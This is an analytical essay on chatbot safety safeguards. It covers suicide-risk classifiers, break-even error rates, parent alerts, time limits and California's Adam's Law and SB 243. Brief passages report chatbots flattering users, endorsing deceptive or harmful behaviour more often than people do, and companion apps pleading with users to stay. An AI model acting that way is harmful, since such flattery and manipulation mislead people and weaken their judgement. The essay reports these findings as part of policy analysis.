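The illustrative suicide classifier with 99% specificity was right in 12% of its flags, so it made about seven mistaken flags for each correct one. At that ratio, a safeguard does net good only if the benefit of helping one person at risk outweighs the harm of seven mistaken interventions. With 99.9% specificity, 57% of flags were correct, and the ratio fell to about 0.75 mistaken flags for each correct one. A safeguard can then do net good even if a mistake does slightly more harm than a success does good. For a detector that is right only 1% of the time, the ratio is 99 to 1.

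The rule also gives the lowest acceptable share of correct triggers, which is C / (B + C). Suppose a crisis banner causes an untroubled user one unit of annoyance (C) and gives someone at risk an average benefit of 20 units (B). The banner then needs to be right about 5% of the time. An overnight lockout might give the person at risk 40 units of benefit but impose a burden of 60 on everyone else. It would have to be right more than 60% of the time, so it would fail even with the better classifier. These numbers are invented, but a company that uses one threshold for both measures assumes they have the same ratio of benefit to burden.

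A lockout may also harm the people it correctly identifies, by leaving them alone at a dangerous moment. If it harms them on average, B is negative and no threshold can make the lockout worthwhile.

A company deciding whether to lower a detector's threshold should consider the ratio of mistaken to correct flags among those the change would add. The ratio across all flags can be misleading. Suppose the detector raises 1.08 million correct flags and 0.8 million mistaken ones, and a lower threshold would add 100,000 correct flags and 3 million mistaken ones. The change would add 30 mistaken flags for each extra correct one, but the overall ratio would be about three to one, which may look acceptable.

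The rule also works for break reminders, if a correct trigger means one that reaches somebody who would be better off stopping. Suppose half of the reminders reach such people, and 1% of those people stop, which is roughly the rate among gamblers who saw a pop-up. Then one in 200 reminders would lead somebody to stop. If dismissing a reminder takes two seconds, the other 199 would take less than seven minutes in total, and an hour of extra sleep for one person is probably worth that. This estimate leaves out irritation, and some of the gamblers would have stopped anyway. Still, a safeguard that nearly everyone ignores can be worth having if the burden is small enough.

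### What the rule leaves out

Preventing a death is worth so much that it can outweigh every other factor. Suppose saving one life is worth as much as avoiding a million mistaken lockouts, and one in every 10,000 correctly triggered lockouts saves a life. The average benefit of a correct lockout is then 100 times the harm of a mistaken one, so the safeguard is easily justified even if only 12% of triggers are correct. If lockouts save no lives, the safeguard may well not be justified at that rate.

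An ordinary trial could not show whether a safeguard prevents suicides. About 14 in every 100,000 Americans die by suicide each year. By the usual statistical standards, a trial in the general population would need roughly 11 million people in each group for a year to detect a 10% fall. Researchers have to measure more common outcomes instead, such as whether people contact a helpline or confide in a friend, and assume that these lead to fewer deaths. Supporters of a drastic safeguard can justify it by assuming that it saves a few more lives, so they should also have to consider whether it could cause deaths, for example by teaching people to hide suicidal thoughts.

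The rule also ignores how harm is distributed. It counts a hundred people who each see one unneeded banner the same as one crime novelist who sees a hundred. Alerts to parents might cause an awkward evening in most families and a beating in a few, and an average would not show how severe the harm was in those few. It would be fairer to limit the worst outcomes before adding anything up, for example by capping how often the product interrupts one person or checking for signs of abuse before alerting a parent.

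Finally, the rule compares a safeguard only with doing nothing. A safeguard can pass and still be worse than a gentler one, so the necessity step is still needed.

### Five safeguards compared

All the safeguards below have a legitimate aim, so the table covers the other three steps. "E" marks an entry that is based on evidence, sometimes from another kind of product, and "A" marks an assumption or judgement.

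| Safeguard | Does it work? | Is there a gentler option? | Balance for adults | Balance for minors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dismissible break reminder | Perhaps a little; about 1% of gamblers stopped after a pop-up (E) | Hardly (A) | Proportionate if they can turn it off (A) | Proportionate, and on by default (A) |
| Visible switch to another model | It improves replies (E), but may not improve users' wellbeing (A) | Letting users choose in advance (A) | Proportionate for acute distress, not for every emotional topic (A) | Proportionate, with somewhat more room for caution (A) |
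| Silent switch | As for a visible switch (E, A) | A visible switch (A) | Disproportionate unless a trial shows that a label does harm (A) | The same (A) |
| Parent alert | It can bring help to the child, but nobody has published results (A) | A direct helpline connection, or an alert to another adult (A) | Disproportionate; adults can name a contact instead (A) | Proportionate for imminent danger, after human review and a check for danger at home (A) |
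| Time limit | Gaming limits produced no clear lasting fall in play (E) | A reminder, or a limit the family sets (A) | Disproportionate unless self-imposed (A) | Defensible as a default that parents can change, less so at 16 or 17 (A) |

The evidence all concerns whether a safeguard works, and much of it is indirect. None of it settles whether a safeguard is proportionate, so the critics of proportionality are right that the verdicts depend on values. Some verdicts also depend on facts that a trial could establish. For example, the case for a silent switch would be far stronger if distressed users who saw a label abandoned the conversation much more often than those who did not.

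Alerts and time limits are judged differently for adults and minors mainly because parents have authority over their children, not because anyone has shown that these measures work better on minors. A time limit may affect a 17-year-old and an 18-year-old in the same way, but only the 17-year-old's bedtime is a parent's responsibility.

Adam's Law makes parent alerts more transparent to the child but also adds a privacy risk. According to the enacted text on GovBuddy, a company that alerts a parent to a threat of suicide or self-harm must also tell the child, though the child cannot refuse the alert. The company must then keep any record of a conversation that indicates serious self-harm, or a risk of it, for at least three years, and may not delete the child's account during that time. These records could help a family or a court find out what happened. But if a girl's song lyrics set off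 a mistaken alert, they could stay on file until she is an adult.

### What outsiders would need to know

Anyone outside the companies has to guess the numbers in the break-even rule. For each safeguard, a company could publish which kinds of message trigger it, how many triggers are correct and how many cases it misses. It could describe the categories without revealing the phrases that set off the detector.

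Reading a few hundred flagged conversations is enough to estimate what share of flags are correct. Missed cases are harder to count. If 0.15% of users show explicit suicidal signs, a random sample of 10,000 users would include about 15 of them, too few to distinguish a classifier that catches 80% of cases from one that catches 95%. Reviewers would find missed cases faster by reading more of the conversations that scored just below the threshold, as long as they corrected for this oversampling when estimating the rate of missed cases.

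Randomised trials would help to estimate a safeguard's benefits and drawbacks. A company should not withhold crisis help from a control group, but it can compare two reasonable versions, such as a reply that repeats the helpline number and one that asks what is keeping the person from calling. It can also introduce a new safeguard to users in random order, so that those still waiting serve as the comparison group. To avoid selective reporting, the company should announce beforehand what it will measure and publish the results even if they are disappointing.

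If users are told that a safeguard has been applied, they can recognise a mistake and appeal to have it corrected. How much of an appeal they need depends on the safeguard. A banner needs only a close button, while an adult the software has mistaken for a child needs a quick way back to the ordinary product. An appeal that takes until noon is useless to someone locked out overnight, so a lockout would need a human check before it takes effect.

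Companies also have an interest in good results, so someone independent has to check their figures. Auditors can check them against confidential records. Researchers with access to anonymised data can ask questions that neither the company nor the auditor thought of, such as whether alerts lead teenagers to write less about abuse. With a fixed review date, legislators would then have to look at the results. For example, a rule limiting minors' time on chatbots could lapse after three years unless legislators renewed it.

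### What California will find out

Adam's Law is the only US law that requires both a comprehensive risk assessment for child users and independent child safety audits of companion chatbots, according to *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). SB 243 requires yearly reports to California's Office of Suicide Prevention, starting in July 2027. The table compares both laws with what outsiders would need to judge whether a safeguard is proportionate.

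| What outsiders need | Adam's Law | SB 243 reports |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger criteria and error rates | A public, high-level description of crisis protocols and age checks; no error rates | Protocols and the number of crisis referrals; no error rates |
| Randomised trials | None, though audits must document tests of whether protections work | None |
| Notice and appeal | Notice to a child when the company alerts a parent; channels for complaints, but no right of appeal | None |
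| Independent audits | By 2029, then every two years | None |
| Researcher access | None beyond public summaries | Published data from the reports |
| Review date | None | None |

For existing chatbots, the first audit under Adam's Law is not due until January 2029. The audit will mainly check whether the company has policies for meeting each requirement and has followed them. A company could pass by closing every child's session after one hour, even if the children then moved to another app. The auditor must also describe how the company tested its protections against harm, which is the most promising part of the audit, but the law does not require a count of how often those protections were triggered by mistake.

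Few people will read the full audit report. The company keeps it, sends the attorney general a summary within 30 business days and posts a high-level summary online within 90 days. The attorney general can obtain the full report "for cause" but must keep it confidential. The June version of the bill would have made more information available. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, it called for yearly audits, researcher access to anonymised audit data and a yearly public report from the attorney general. Oakland Privacy, an advocacy group, asked for audits every two years, and the final law adopted that interval. The law also dropped researcher access and the yearly public report, which will make it much harder for anyone outside the government to learn from the audits.

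Companies with less than $500 million in yearly revenue need no audit before 2032. A group representing startups had fairly objected that audits would cost small firms disproportionately. But the exemption probably covers most of the companion apps that sent users pleas to stay in the tests by De Freitas and colleagues. An app's revenue is a poor measure of how much harm it can do to a lonely child. A cheaper, narrower audit for small companies would have been better than no audit.

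The law has two versions of its audit section, and which one applies depends on AB 1405, a separate bill on AI auditors. AB 1405 became law on 9 September, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), so the shorter version should apply. That version omits the longer one's rules on auditors' independence and its requirement that the lead auditor certify the results under penalty of perjury. AB 1405 should fill at least part of this gap because, according to CIO Dive, it creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity.

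The complaint channels are more useful for reporting danger than for correcting unnecessary interventions. Companies must let third parties report incidents that involve a risk to a child, but an adult stuck in a child's version of a chatbot has no such incident to report. By January 2028, the attorney general must open a channel for complaints about companion chatbots in general, which should also accept complaints about mistaken safeguards.

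The SB 243 reports will be even less useful for judging whether safeguards help. *Senate Bill No. 243* (LegiScan, 2025) limits them to the referral count and the company's protocols, so a company that wanted to publish its error rates would have to do so elsewhere.

A reader who saw only the number of referrals might even think that a less accurate classifier was helping more people. In the earlier example with 800 million users, the classifier with 99% specificity would produce about 9 million referrals a week and the one with 99.9% specificity about 1.9 million, but both would reach the same 1.08 million people at risk.

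TechNet, an industry group, objected to Adam's Law partly because legislators had no record of whether SB 243 was working. It was right about the timing, since the first reports are due just as the new duties begin, but waiting for them would not have helped much because they do not cover outcomes. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that an early draft of SB 243 required independent audits and that legislators removed the requirement before passing the bill. TechNet says they did so after companies explained the cost and the risk to confidential information, so the industry helped create the lack of evidence that TechNet later objected to.

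### Targeted rules or broad duties

A law can forbid specific conduct, such as expressing romantic interest in a child, or it can set a general goal, such as preventing foreseeable emotional harm, and let the company decide how to meet it. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a US think tank, argues for targeted rules in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026). Ambrose supports crisis referrals, parental controls, more research and an optional signal from a device that its user is a child. She opposes mandatory time limits and break reminders, age checks for everyone, bans on flattery, and rules based on vague definitions of harm.

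Her most persuasive argument is the familiar one that a company facing liability may keep teenagers away from useful answers about eating disorders or sexuality if it can't tell what counts as harmful. She also points out that a law aimed at emotional attachment has little reason to cover a shop's customer service bot. SB 243 and Adam's Law already exempt such bots.

Ambrose's objection to time limits is partly right. Children can evade them with a second account, which fits the experience with gaming. She also argues that government-set limits undermine parents. This argument is less convincing against Adam's Law, because a parent with a linked account can change the limit, and Ambrose wants parents to be able to set one. The disagreement is about the default limit and about children who have no linked parent to change it.

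Ambrose's defence of flattery is the weakest part of her argument. She cites a 2026 study in *Science* as proof that users prefer flattering models even when the advice is bad, and concludes that removing flattery would take away something many of them want. The Assembly committee's analysis cites what appears to be the same study for the opposite purpose. The study found that AI answers endorsed deceptive, harmful or illegal behaviour 49% more often than people did, and that after a single flattering conversation, participants were less willing to take responsibility for a conflict and repair it. Users may prefer flattery even when it is bad for them, and a 13-year-old's preference is an especially poor reason to provide it.

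Ambrose also proposes a heavier safeguard. She wants Congress to require AI companions that act like teachers, therapists or nurses to report suspected abuse, as those professionals must. If only 12% of these reports were right, about seven in eight would accuse the wrong people. Under the break-even rule, this duty would need a far more accurate trigger than a crisis banner does.

Child safety groups have often wanted broader duties. In 2025, more than two dozen organisations supported AB 1064, the California bill that Newsom vetoed, according to Common Sense Media's *Kids’ Online Safety and Consumer Groups Urge Senate Passage of AB 1064*. In an April 2026 letter, *SB 1119 and AB 2023*, the University of San Diego's Children's Advocacy Institute opposed the bill that became Adam's Law, and its twin, unless legislators amended them. By July, the institute would support Adam's Law if legislators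 borrowed from New York's bill, which built on AB 1064. Brookings' *Why AI companions need public health regulation, not tech oversight* describes another broad approach, a duty of loyalty meant to stop chatbots from creating emotional dependence.

The best argument for breadth is that companies can escape a narrow rule. Ambrose wants the law to separate AI companions from general assistants such as ChatGPT, which she says was not designed for companionship. But Adam Raine was using ChatGPT, so a rule limited to companion apps would have missed the case that gave Adam's Law its name. California's definition depends more on a chatbot's abilities than on its marketing, as Eichen and Leong (2026) explain in *Adam's Law*. McQue (2026), in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*, reports that technology firms are trying to shape state rules to exempt some of their key products.

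A list of forbidden conduct also goes out of date. Legislators writing one in 2023 might have banned sexual content and self-harm instructions but overlooked flattery or a chatbot's ability to remember what users confide in it. Supporters of Adam's Law add that parents can't keep up with every new setting, so the company should have to make the product safe by default.

The weakness of a broad duty is that it requires companies to prevent harms whose causes researchers do not yet understand. The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026) found little evidence so far that particular design features cause emotional harm across the population, although a growing number of studies link chatbot use with such harm. A company that must prevent every foreseeable harm without knowing its cause may find it safest to exclude children.

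The proportionality test suggests that legislators should ban specific harmful conduct when they can name it, because a ban is less restrictive than a general duty and makes the general duty unnecessary. If they cannot name the conduct, they can still require companies to look for new dangers, which does not by itself block any conversation, and to reduce any they find.

Adam's Law comes fairly close to this. Before releasing a new or substantially changed chatbot, a company must assess risks that include severe, foreseeable emotional harm "to a reasonable child". A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce objected that children differ too much for this standard to mean anything. The objection would be strong if any upset child could sue over the risk assessment, but only public prosecutors can enforce it, with penalties of up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation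 and $15,000 for an intentional one. Children who suffer actual harm can sue only over the more specific duties, such as crisis protocols, default settings and the list of conduct to prevent.

Legislators also made the rule on flattery clearer. The June bill banned "excessively sycophantic" replies and defined them by their effect on a user's autonomy. The enacted law requires reasonable measures against "excessive praise or flattery that is disproportionate to the context". A company still has to use judgement, but it can test its chatbot's replies for praise.

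Connecticut chose the broader approach that California's governor had vetoed. Tobey and colleagues explain that its law forbids companies to offer minors a companion chatbot if it is reasonably foreseeable that the chatbot is capable of certain harmful interactions. Because that law and most of Adam's Law take effect in the same year, researchers could ask chatbots the same questions from teenagers' accounts in both states, before and after the laws take effect, and record how often the chatbots refuse to answer and how many companies bar minors.
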